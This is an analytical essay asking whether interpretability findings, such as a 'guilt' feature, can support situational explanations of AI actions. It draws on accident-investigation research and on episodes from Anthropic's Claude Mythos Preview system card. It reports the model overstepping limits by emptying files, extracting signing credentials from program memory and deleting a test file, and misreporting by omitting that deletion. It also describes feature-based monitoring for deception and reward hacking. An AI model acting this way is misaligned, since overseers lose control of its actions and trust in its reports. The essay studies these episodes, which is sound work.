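# From circuits to situations: whether interpretability can say that an AI system noticed something and therefore acted

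## One action explained in two ways

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what an AI system does in terms people can understand. Mechanistic interpretability researchers record the numbers that a neural network computes, match some of them to concepts such as "Texas" or "guilt", and trace how those concepts lead to an output. People who investigate accidents, or who study how skilled workers get through an ordinary day, give situational explanations, which account for an action by what the actor noticed, was trying to do and knew at the time.

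Resilience engineering relies on situational explanations. Researchers in this field of safety research study how organisations, and the people and machines in them, adjust before, during and after disturbances so that they keep performing as required, which follows Hollnagel's definition of a resilient system in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*. They study everyday functioning as well as failure, and Herrera (2018), in *Resilience Engineering and Indicators of Resilience*, traces this broadening of safety work back to the field's beginnings.

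The question is whether the things interpretability researchers find inside a network can support a situational explanation when the actor is an AI system.

### The emptied files

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a small episode that can be explained in both ways. Anthropic offered this language model to a limited set of partners in April 2026. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of a text, then train further to answer requests and carry out tasks. In some of that further training, the model works as an agent, meaning it runs in a loop with tools and its outputs are actions, such as commands or file edits.

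In this episode, the model's task was a code change that involved deleting files. Because of a bug in the training scenario, it never received the tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead, and Anthropic accepts this as a valid solution. While the model considered this strategy, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active.

As a language model processes an input, it computes a very large set of numbers called activations. Most of the individual units that produce these numbers do several unrelated jobs, as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) explains, so reading them one at a time reveals little. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a large stock of learned directions, using only a few at a time. Under that constraint, many of the directions turn out to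 match a concept that a person can recognise. Each direction is called a feature, and it is active when the model's activations contain a good deal of it. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the network.

Researchers label a feature afterwards, by collecting the passages of text on which it is most active and naming what they have in common. Lindsey and colleagues, who used a method closely related to the sparse autoencoder on an earlier Claude model, call their own short labels "very rough interpretations" that miss considerable detail. The phrase about guilt and shame is a label of this kind. It summarises the texts that most activate the feature, and it may describe the feature's role in a file-editing task well or badly.

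A circuit is a set of features or other components, together with the connections through which they produce a behaviour. In the standard illustration, from Lindsey and colleagues, a model completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found that features for Dallas excite features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a parallel sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This test matters because a circuit diagram is only a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the network and sees the predicted change. The researchers say that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For the emptied files, Anthropic published only the one feature and no circuit.

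### What a tool team could do with each account

The explanation in terms of features is that the feature for guilt and shame was active when Claude Mythos Preview planned to overwrite the files with empty content. A fuller version would list the other active features and the circuit that led from the request to the overwriting, which no one has traced. The situational explanation is that the system was trying to finish a change that required deleting the files, noticed it had no tool for deleting them, and therefore emptied them.

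Suppose the engineers who maintain the agent's tools receive both accounts. They can use the situational account to decide what to fix and check. They can restore the deletion tool and search the other training scenarios for tasks that require deleting something but provide no way to do it. They can also have the agent receive an explicit message to stop and report the problem when a tool is missing. Since an emptied file still exists under its old name, they can check whether it will cause errors in other programs and whether the test should have accepted this solution.

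The same engineers can do very little with the feature account. They can't fix guilt by changing a file system, and a feature of that kind could become active in a thousand episodes that have nothing to do with missing tools. They could use it as an alarm, though, which is close to how the episode was found. Anthropic listed worrying concepts, among them reward hacking (getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend), deception and distress, and found features that correspond to them. It then sampled transcripts during training and flagged those in which a feature's peak activation fell in the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A pipeline that runs on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading a text about the concept. People then reviewed the most concerning groups by hand. Without such a search,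 probably no one would have picked out this training transcript, since the model had solved the task.

The feature account would be useful to a monitoring team because it showed where to look. But a person still had to read the transcript to learn that a tool was missing.

Work on AI incidents has begun to ask for situational explanations. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adopt the idea, used in aviation and other safety-critical industries, that an accident has a chain of causes. They look for those causes in how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, such as a tool being unavailable, and how it handled the task. In one example, a customer-support agent normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice, but limits on the number of requests sometimes block the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead.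 Without knowing that the lookup was blocked, someone might conclude that the model is poor at its job, rather than raise the limit or have the agent tell the customer that it can't access the history.

The resemblance to the emptied files is close, and resilience engineers would recognise it. According to the publisher's description of *Resilience Engineering Concepts and Precepts*, they see failure as a result of the adaptations people need to cope with a complex world, not as a breakdown. Emptying a file that one cannot delete is such an adaptation, and it would have counted as clever if the test at the end had been slightly different.

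Ezell and colleagues also divide the agent's handling of a task into four steps: observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. In the case of the files, this division shows that "noticed that the tool was missing" is ambiguous. The system may have registered the absence and treated it as an accident to work around, or it may have taken the absence as a sign that it was not supposed to delete anything and gone ahead by another route. Both explanations fit the same commands, but they call for different repairs. If the system treated the absence as an accident, restoring the tool fixes the problem. If it took the absence as a prohibition and worked around it, the engineers also have a problem with how it treats prohibitions, which restoring the tool will only hide.

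Anthropic leans towards the prohibition. It worries that training on the episode would teach the model to ignore "an implied restriction, which the model internally represents as morally wrong", and that the lesson might spread to other kinds of disobedience. Yet a few lines earlier it explains the episode by the situation, saying that a bug removed the tool and that the model chose to empty the files as a result. Anyone with the transcript and the configuration of the scenario could have written that explanation without the sparse autoencoder. The feature adds the claim that the model took the workaround to be wrong, and the worry about training rests on that claim.

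### What the feature shows in this episode

For the emptied files, Anthropic reports an active feature and an interpretation of it, but no test of whether the feature helped cause the action. The guilt feature might have pushed the model towards a workaround, or it might have discouraged the overwriting too weakly to prevent it. The network might also have computed the feature and made no use of it. All three possibilities are compatible with the feature being active while the model planned the overwriting.

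The search method weakens the observation further. It selects transcripts in which some worrying feature is unusually active, so finding such a feature in a selected transcript is no surprise. It would help to compare the episode with runs in which the model emptied files while the guilt feature was inactive, or with runs of the same task in which the deletion tool was available, but Anthropic reports neither. It also warns that it ran these analyses on various early versions of the model, which may behave differently from the final one.

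The usual causal test is steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtract it, and watch whether the behaviour changes. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers used its choices to rank the activities by Elo score, the rating used in chess. The direction for "blissful" was more active on the activities that the model preferred, with a correlation of 0.71. This was observational evidence, like the guilt feature in the file episode. The researchers then added the "blissful" direction while the model was reading half of the activities, which raised the Elo scores of those activities by 212 points on average. Adding "hostile" instead lowered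 them by 303. These results make it reasonable to say that the directions influence the choices.

Someone could do the same with the files by rerunning the scenario many times, damping the guilt feature in some runs and amplifying it in others, and counting how often the model empties the files. Anthropic ran steering experiments on destructive actions in a separate investigation within the same document, but those results do not necessarily apply to a different behaviour and a different feature.

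Even if the test succeeded, the word "guilt" would need careful interpretation. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that a representation of an emotion does not imply that the model feels anything. They also found that the representations in their model track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of how any particular character feels, including the AI assistant. If the guilt feature in Claude Mythos Preview behaves similarly, its activity could mean that the system was treating its own plan as wrong, or that the text had come to resemble passages in which somebody does something shameful.

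Chalmers (2025) describes this difficulty in general terms in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Knowing which concepts are active in a system does not tell us what the system represents as being the case. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Even when we know the whole statement, it still matters whether the system believes it, has it as a goal, or is only supposing it for the sake of argument. "Noticed that the tool was missing" attributes to the system both a whole statement and an attitude towards it, while "guilt and shame" supplies only a concept.

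Before turning to the activations, an investigator can also read what the model wrote down. Many agents produce a chain of thought, text in which the model reasons before it acts, and the excerpt that Anthropic published shows the model planning to overwrite the files. A chain of thought often contains the sentences that a situational explanation needs. But as Ezell and colleagues caution, it does not always match the reasoning that produced the action, which is the main reason to want evidence from inside the network as well. They ask developers to keep records of each tool use that include the actions the agent attempted, any errors, the state of the tool before and after, and a description of what the agent was "likely trying to achieve". That description is already an interpretation and part of a situational explanation, and so far whoever writes it can check it only against the transcript.

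### Three proposed bridges

More data alone will not close the gap. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) begins with a thought experiment in which scientists can record and alter every detail of a working brain. It notes that many writers have expected such scientists to remain far from explaining thought. With artificial networks the experiment is nearly real, since researchers can read and change any activation. They still need a principled way to get from those numbers to a description in other terms, and three lines of work offer one.

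The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to language models.

Geiger and colleagues propose a relation called causal abstraction between a network and a small causal model whose variables are meaningful to people. The relation holds when interventions on the network and the model have matching effects under a fixed translation between the two.

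The 2023 post *High-level interpretability* describes a top-down approach, which is to first try to clarify what an objective inside an AI system would be and then develop methods to detect it in the network.

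## What a situational explanation claims

Knowing what a situational explanation claims helps us judge whether any of these approaches can produce one. Safety researchers have refined such explanations of human behavior for decades, and they begin from a principle about why people do what they do.

### Local rationality and everyday work

According to the principle of local rationality, people's actions make sense to them at the time, given their goals, their understanding of the situation and what has their attention. This version comes from *Systems Thinking for Safety*, a 2014 white paper by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe. When a controller fails to spot that two aircraft are on conflicting courses, EUROCONTROL recommends in the section *Principle 2. Local Rationality* finding out what else was competing for the controller's attention and what resources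 and constraints the controller was working with, whereas colleagues tend to ask how anyone could have missed it.

The goals that matter are the ones the person had at the time, which may differ from the organisation's declared goals. A hospital may declare that safety comes first while a nurse is trying to get six patients their medicines before the shift handover. EUROCONTROL also notes that people can handle only so many goals and so much information at once.

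EUROCONTROL claims only that "in most cases" people would not have done something that made no sense to them, so the principle is best read as advice to keep looking. An investigator who concludes that the nurse was careless has probably stopped too early, but no one can tell from the principle alone what she was thinking.

A closely related distinction is between work as imagined, the way people expect a job to go, and work as done, the way workers carry it out to cope with complexity. Rankin, Lundberg and Woltjer observe in *A Framework for Learning from Adaptive Performance* that events often don't fit the plans and textbook examples, and that nurses, air traffic controllers, fire chiefs and control-room operators then fill in the gaps.

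From here on, this report uses an invented example. A hospital's procedure requires nurses to scan the barcodes on a drug and on the patient's wristband before giving a dose. One evening the scanner loses its connection just as a dose is due. The nurse types in both numbers by hand and asks a colleague to read them back to her. Whoever wrote the procedure assumed the scanner would work.

Rankin, Lundberg and colleagues (2014), in *Resilience in Everyday Operations*, offer a framework for analysing adaptations like hers in everyday situations where a system is working near the margins of safety. They drew their examples from nine focus groups with people who work on safety in health care, nuclear power, transport and emergency services, which gives the framework an unusual range. But the examples are limited to what participants remembered and were willing to tell a group, so they may leave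 out adaptations that people make without thinking about them. Rankin and colleagues also devised the variety space diagram, which shows how variability in a system, disturbances and constraints affect people's work.

An analyst can sort the nurse's evening under the same headings. The number of patients and staff on the ward varies from evening to evening. The lost connection is a disturbance, and the time by which the patient needs the dose is a constraint. Reading the numbers back is an adaptation that restores some of the protection the scanner gave. This analysis shows that the adaptation depends on a free colleague, which a report of "scanner failure, no harm" would omit. With only one nurse on duty, the same disturbance would leave no one to check the numbers she typed.

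### Six claims in one sentence

"She noticed that the scanner was down, was trying to give the dose on time, and therefore typed in the numbers by hand." The sentence sounds like a single observation, but anyone who offers it as a lesson is making at least six claims. In general terms, with X for the circumstance and Y for the action, they are:

- X was present. The scanner really had lost its connection.
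- The actor registered X. The nurse took in that the scanner was not working.
- Registering X made a difference to Y. Had she not taken it in, she would have done something else.
- Y served an aim the actor had. She wanted the patient to have the right drug on time.
- The pattern would recur in like circumstances. Other nurses, or the same nurse next week, would also type in the numbers.
- Someone can change something about it. The hospital can repair the network, or keep a spare scanner on the ward.

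The claims about recurrence and change go beyond the literal meaning of the sentence. Investigators add them when they present what happened one evening on one ward as something other wards should know about.

Any of these claims can be false while the others hold. The nurse may have seen the warning on the scanner and typed in the numbers only because she always does, in which case she registered the fault but it didn't affect what she did. Or the missing beep may have prompted her to type them in out of habit, without her realizing that the connection was gone.

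Saying that someone noticed something also implies that it was true. If the scanner was working and the nurse misread an indicator light, we should say that she believed the scanner was down. Local rationality applies equally well in this case, because a mistaken understanding can explain an action just as a correct one can. But the hospital would need to fix the light rather than the network.

Claude Mythos Preview emptied files when it had no tool for deleting them. The scenario's configuration shows that the tool was missing. Anthropic attributes this to a bug, so deleting the files was not prohibited. Because a system can notice only what is true, the model can't have noticed that it was not allowed to delete them. At most, it mistook the missing tool for a restriction.

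The evidence for the other claims is uneven. The model's written plan fits the claim that it registered the missing tool. The claim that registering this affected what the model did is plausible, since deletion is the obvious way to get rid of a file, but it is an inference from a single run. A model that sometimes empties files even when it can delete them could have produced the same transcript.

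An investigator can't establish the claim about the model's aim from its action here. The task suggests an aim, which is to make the code change that someone had asked for, but emptying the files also counted as a valid solution. A model trying to do what the user wanted and a model trying to get its work past a check would both have emptied them.

The same document describes two similar-looking episodes that bear on recurrence. In one, the model concluded that it could not complete a browser task with the tools it had, and used the computer's application finder to run commands directly. In the other, a user asked it to fix a bug and submit the change with a cryptographic signature, but the signing credentials were missing. The model searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. In all three episodes, something the model needed was missing and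 it found another route. But Anthropic chose these episodes because they were notable, so we can't infer from them how often a missing tool leads to a workaround.

The credentials episode also shows how much a lesson can depend on the details. The model reported the missing credentials and began its search after the user replied, "But you did it before!" An engineer who had read only about the emptied files might miss this and conclude that agents should report a missing tool and wait.

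The remaining claim is that someone can change something. For the files, this claim is the easiest to support, because engineers can restore the tool.

### Root causes, error categories, violations and justifications

A situational explanation is easy to confuse with other common answers to "why did this happen?", such as a root cause. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) begins with a parable about a man who must enter one number when a screen flashes A and another when it flashes B. One day he enters the A number at the B signal, and the machine blows up. Many people blame the operator. Others blame the managers and designers who created the conditions for the mistake. The designers protest that they followed the rules of their profession, and someone else mentions deadlines and budgets.

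Someone can offer a further cause at each step, so the search for causes ends where people choose to stop asking. Woods and colleagues therefore treat an error as the start of an investigation and hold that incidents develop through several failures in combination. The bug is the obvious candidate for the root cause of the emptied files. It explains why the tool was missing, but not why the model emptied the files when it could have stopped and said so. A more cautious agent could have met the same bug and left the files alone.

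An error category groups an action with similar ones. Anthropic sorted the unwanted actions of Claude Mythos Preview into categories such as "task cheating", "overeagerness" and "destructive actions". It then cut transcripts off just before such actions and had two versions of the model continue them, one trained only to predict text and the other fully trained. Task cheating and overeagerness increased most between the two versions, while destructive actions became slightly less common.

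That comparison requires categories. But an engineer who sees the search for credentials labelled "overeagerness" learns nothing from the label about the missing credentials or what the user said. Woods and colleagues stress that errors are heterogeneous, so two episodes with the same label may have nothing in common that would help prevent another.

To charge someone with violating a rule is to compare what they did with what the rule required. The nurse violated the scanning procedure regardless of what she noticed or wanted, and would have done so even if no one had ever told her about the procedure. A situational explanation can also be complete where no rule exists. In Anthropic's account of the emptied files, the model broke no explicit instruction.

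Justifications are the hardest to keep separate from explanations, because the same sentence can serve as both. In another training episode, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test that had been passing, and the model deleted the file containing that test. It reasoned that "removing a file is different" from modifying one and that the file was old and redundant. It later reported that the five tests passed but did not mention the deletion.

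The model's statement there is a justification, since it gives grounds on which the deletion might be acceptable. To explain the deletion, an investigator would have to establish whether those grounds produced it, or whether the model wrote them to cover a choice that came about in some other way. A justification can be sound even if it had no influence on the action, and explaining an action correctly does not show that it was defensible. For example, an investigator who shows that the nurse's shortcut made sense to her has not yet shown whether she was right to take it.

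### How investigators obtain these accounts from people

Investigators rely mainly on interviews, records and observation, and each helps with different claims.

The critical decision method is an interview designed for this purpose. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s from studies of fire commanders. The interviewer asks an experienced person to recount, from beginning to end, an incident in which their decisions mattered. Together they then build a timeline and mark the points where the person could have acted differently. For each point, the interviewer asks what the person saw or heard, what they knew, what they were trying to achieve and which options they considered. The interviewer ends with hypothetical questions, such as whether a novice would have noticed the same cue.

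EUROCONTROL gives similar advice on interviews. Investigators should let people tell the story as they experienced it, concentrate on what those people knew at the time, and not settle for the first explanation. EUROCONTROL also wants the people who do the work to take part as co-investigators and help make sense of the findings.

Interviews are the main source for what the actor registered and wanted. Records, such as radar tracks, device logs and voice recordings, are better for establishing that X was present and when Y happened. They can also contradict an interview. If the scanner's log shows a working connection all evening, for example, the nurse misread something. To establish recurrence, someone has to watch ordinary work. An issue of HindSight, EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, on learning from everyday work has an article by Alberto Rodriguez de la Flor about monitoring normal operations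 at ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation provider.

These ideas have also reached international regulators. In *SRM Methods Overview and analysis based on systems thinking* (2026), ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, compares about half a dozen methods for managing safety risk by how well they align with systems thinking.

Interviews, records and observation give only indirect evidence that registering X made a difference to Y. That claim is about what would have happened otherwise, and no one can send the nurse back to the same minute with a working scanner. The interviewer can ask her what she would have done and look at what she does on evenings when the scanner works.

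EUROCONTROL's warning against counterfactual reasoning concerns judgements that someone should or could have acted differently, which people make with knowledge the actor didn't have. It doesn't rule out asking what the nurse would have done with a working scanner, because that question changes one circumstance and leaves her knowledge and goals as they were.

### Hindsight and the investigator's own aims

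Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how an event ended to see the ending as more obvious, and the earlier decisions as worse or better, than they could have seemed at the time. Investigators are very prone to it. EUROCONTROL describes how analysts may spend days using sophisticated tools to study what took a few seconds, and how something that looks plainly wrong afterwards then seems to have been so all along. One of Woods and colleagues' basic premises is that knowing the outcome biases judgements about the process that led to it.

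Anthropic knows two facts about the emptied files that were not part of the task as the model received it. A bug had removed the tool, which makes the workaround look harmless in hindsight, and a feature labeled with guilt was active, which makes it look like knowing disobedience.

One remedy is to reconstruct, minute by minute, what was available to the actor. Another is to study work that ended normally, so that no bad outcome biases the analysis. Both help, but an accident investigator still begins because something went wrong, and reads every earlier decision knowing that a disaster followed.

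Investigators also tend to find what they are looking for. Woods and colleagues write that researchers in their own field "have certain goals that influence what they see", and that none of them is a detached observer. A researcher who traces a disaster to the organisation is claiming a right to redesign the jobs of hundreds of workers and managers, and the finding may end up in a lawsuit. Woods and colleagues answer that researchers should accept that they are participants, whose purpose is to make systems safer. This acknowledges the bias but does little to correct it. EUROCONTROL's recommendation to collect several people's perspectives does more, because a second witness can contradict the investigator's preferred explanation.

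Local rationality adds another difficulty, because an investigator with enough freedom in choosing the goal can make any action look sensible. The investigator can say the nurse typed in the numbers to protect the patient if that looks careful, or because she wanted to go home if it looks careless. The explanation is informative only when something other than the action itself supports the goal. For example, her asking a colleague to read the numbers back supports the goal of protecting the patient, because a nurse in a hurry to leave would probably have skipped that step.

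### What people can report about their own reasons

The most damaging objection is to the interviews. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their judgements and choices. In their best-known experiment, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had played any part when asked about it directly.

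In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions that asked them, for example, to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but when the researchers asked them to explain their answers, they almost never mentioned the pairs. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

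People also reported influences that were not there. Researchers gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact the students reported, but 86% of those who read it believed it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect when they saw it afterwards.

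That agreement is central to Nisbett and Wilson's explanation. They propose that people explain their own behaviour by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would, rather than by looking inside and finding the cause. Their reports will therefore be correct when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

The participants in these experiments knew about the stockings, the word pairs and the passage, and they knew how they had responded. They were wrong about whether those things had influenced their responses. Of the six claims, this is the one that registering X made a difference to Y.

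Other studies that Nisbett and Wilson review suggest that people can also misreport what they used to think. In one, participants wrote essays against their own opinion, and some of them changed their minds as a result. When the researchers asked what their opinion had been a week earlier, those people gave their new opinion as the old one. Similarly, when an interviewer asks a controller how the situation looked before the accident, the controller may describe their present understanding instead of the one they had then.

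Nisbett and Wilson list several weaknesses in their own evidence. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some participants may have been right that another factor mattered more than the one the researchers varied. Some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The studies also don't rule out that people could report accurately if, for example, someone trained them to pay attention to their thinking and interrupted them mid-thought.

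Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of how polarised opinion on introspection had become. Ericsson and Simon defended verbal reports as sound data, provided that researchers are careful about when and how they collect them. On this view, people who think aloud during a task give better evidence than people who explain themselves afterwards, as they do in most accident interviews.

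*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a more recent reply, argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment. It claims that they expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision process, when its proper object is the process itself, and that they confuse introspection with remembering or reasoning about oneself. If this is right, a shopper may report accurately that she compared the pairs and found one of them smoother, while having no idea why shoppers kept choosing the pair on the right. This would support much of what interviewers collect, but not the "therefore" in a situational explanation, which is a claim about causes.

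The better defence for accident investigators is that a dead scanner, unlike the position of a pair of stockings, is conspicuous and a very plausible reason for typing in numbers by hand. By Nisbett and Wilson's own account, then, the nurse's report should be correct. But any experienced colleague would have guessed the same reason without asking her. The interview is most useful for learning things the colleague could not have guessed, such as that the scanner had already failed twice that evening and took ten minutes to restart.

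Hospitals and airlines redesign equipment based on workers' accounts of how a circumstance affected them, without proof that it had that effect. If researchers require such proof for every claim about an AI system, they are applying a stricter standard than they apply to a nurse's account.

Researchers can get better evidence for the claim about difference from an AI system than from a person. Anthropic took real transcripts in which Claude Mythos Preview had done something destructive, cut them off just before the action, and had the model continue again from that point. It found that destructive actions generally became less likely when the model reasoned in writing before acting.

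It is harder to establish what the model registered and wanted than what the nurse saw and wanted. Investigators assume that she can see a scanner and want a patient to get well, because they can do both themselves, so they only have to find out what she saw and wanted that evening. They can't take either ability for granted in a neural network. When a model writes that it noticed a missing tool, it may be reporting something that happened in its processing, or giving an explanation that a reasonable person would find plausible, as the students did with the detergent.

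## Marr's levels, and where circuits and situations fall among them

When a model writes that it noticed a missing tool, researchers can examine the processing behind the words, which no investigator can do with a nurse. They can describe that processing in terms ranging from the numbers in a single layer to the purpose of the whole system. Cognitive scientists often sort such descriptions by David Marr's three levels, which he meant to apply to any system that processes information.

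### One sum at three levels

At Marr's computational level, an analyst asks what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. One of Marr's own examples was a cash register, which adds up prices. As Ku and colleagues recount, shoppers expect the same total in whatever order the cashier rings up the items, and addition has that property.

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the other two levels to the cash register. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and what steps it takes. A register could represent prices in decimal, binary or Roman numerals. If it uses decimal, it can add the digits from right to left, carrying a one whenever a sum reaches ten. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out these steps, such as toothed wheels in an old register or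 a silicon chip in a new one.

Suppose the register shows 85 instead. We know this is a mistake because we know the machine is supposed to add. We can guess that it dropped the carried one because we know the algorithm. To repair it, we have to find which wheel has lost a tooth.

A language model can also add, but by a different procedure. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, Lindsey and colleagues found that separate circuits compute the last digit of a sum and its approximate size. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that feed into features promoting an answer that ends in 5. To add 36 and 59, one part of the network would compute the final 5 while another estimated that the total is in the nineties. The model and the register have the same computational description,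 but a person who assumed that the model carries a one would be wrong about its algorithm.

### Language models at three levels

Ku and colleagues begin their computational description of a language model with its training task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). They infer that a model will do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. In one experiment they describe, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. Researchers can predict this kind of pattern without looking inside the network.

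Ku and colleagues recommend studying the algorithmic level with the methods of cognitive psychologists, who infer a procedure from the errors it produces. For example, models that process images easily find an object that stands out by a single feature, but when only a combination of features distinguishes the target, they do worse as the number of objects grows. People show the same pattern, which suggests that the models also process many items at once and confuse features that the items share. Ku and colleagues put circuits and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level, as counterparts of the neurons and neural circuits that neuroscientists study.

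Hamrick and Mohamed's *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) proposed applying Marr's levels to machine learning when language models were far less capable. One of their cases, which *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) summarises, is a network that learns which actions earn the most reward. Choosing those actions is the computational level, the learning procedure is the algorithmic level, and the network's architecture and other software choices are the implementation level. This describes how someone builds and trains a network, but not how the trained network picks an action, which is what people who trace circuits want to know.

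Researchers disagree about which of Marr's levels circuit work reaches. Ku and colleagues place it at the implementation level, and He and colleagues mostly agree, though they see some work starting on algorithms. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) places studies of internal mechanisms roughly at the algorithmic level and limits implementation to the physical circuits and the neuron-level rules of training. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* argues that recent methods let researchers study the representations and algorithms of trained models directly.

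Much of this disagreement is about words. One way to settle a particular case is to ask whether the claim would still hold if different parts carried out the same procedure. "The network works out the last digit separately from the size" could be true of many networks, so it is a claim about an algorithm, while "These forty features in these layers do it" is a claim about implementation. Papers on circuits usually make both kinds of claim, and Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between the two levels.

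The computational level is a more serious gap. He and colleagues call it "perhaps primary" and say that interpretability researchers have relatively neglected it. They use deception as an example. A circuit study might show which units take part when a model deceives someone. A study of the algorithm would examine how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how these together determine what it writes. Neither would establish what purpose deception serves in the model's overall behaviour, or what would count as success. For the emptied files, the corresponding question is what purpose emptying them served.

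### From Dallas to Austin

The Dallas example shows what a circuit finding does and doesn't contain. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it might first work out the state and then the capital, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training. Both would produce the same answer, so Lindsey and colleagues looked inside the model.

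They first built a copy of the model that is easier to interpret. Each layer of a language model has one component, called attention, that moves information between positions in the text, and another that processes the information at each position. They trained a network with 30 million features to imitate the second kind. The imitation is imperfect. For a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues report that the copy's most likely next token matched the original's for only half of their test prompts. When the researchers study a prompt, they therefore add the discrepancy back in as "error nodes", which restore the original output but nobody can interpret. They also hold attention fixed as it was when the original model read the prompt.

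They then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are mainly the features active on the prompt, and its connections represent how much each feature contributes to others and to the next token. These graphs are enormous, so the researchers remove the parts that affect the output least. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain.

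The simple chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin appears only after researchers group the features by hand. They label the features, then merge those they judge to have related meanings and similar roles into a "supernode" with a name such as "Texas". One feature in the Texas group responds to law and government in that state, which has little to do with naming its capital. Grouping is necessary because individual features are often narrower than the concepts people want. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during", looked for a feature that was active on all of them, and found none. They concede that grouping by hand is laborious and probably loses information.

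The resulting diagram has the two steps, but also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The model seems to work out the answer and use a shortcut at the same time.

To test the diagram, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also swapped Texas for California and tried other replacements. Some replacements, none of them American states, needed a stronger push, perhaps because they fitted less naturally into the model's procedure.

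The researchers chose the groups and labels before they measured these effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. Still, the tests are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues explain that they usually change several features at once, check only the direction of the effect, and intervene up to whichever layer gives the largest effect. Their predictions are reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse many layers later.

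The Dallas prompt is also one of the minority for which the method worked, and even in such cases Lindsey and colleagues believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They warn that someone using the method to audit a model for dangerous reasoning would be quite likely to miss that reasoning.

These attribution graphs have two limitations that would matter particularly in the case of the emptied files. Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they don't explain why the model attended to what it did. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, the model correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers had to investigate further to find features that respond to correct answers. The graphs also include only active features, although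 a feature's inactivity can matter. In another case, the model failed to admit ignorance because other features had suppressed the ones for "can't answer". Claude Mythos Preview had to register that a tool was missing. It might do so by attending to the list of tools and finding no match, or through a feature that would have been active if the tool had been there, and a graph of this kind could miss either process.

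Lindsey and colleagues called their method a stepping stone and expected to replace it. The interpretability company Goodfire has since tried the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood, in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. This is a useful test because researchers can compare the graph with a known answer, which they couldn't do for most of the original examples.

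### An action is longer than a token

Even a perfect attribution graph would only partly explain the emptied files, because it explains one token on one prompt. A model writes a command one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. To overwrite a file, it has to write the tool name, the file path, some punctuation and the empty content, which might take several dozen tokens. Each token would have its own graph, and most of these graphs would explain little about why the model emptied the files. For example, the graph for a closing quotation mark would show that the model had opened a quotation.

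The decision probably came earlier. The model wrote a plan to overwrite the files before it did so, and a graph for the first token of the command might lead back to that plan. But for this graph the plan is part of the prompt, so explaining why the model wrote it would take more graphs, one for each important word of the plan, and these might lead back to still earlier reasoning.

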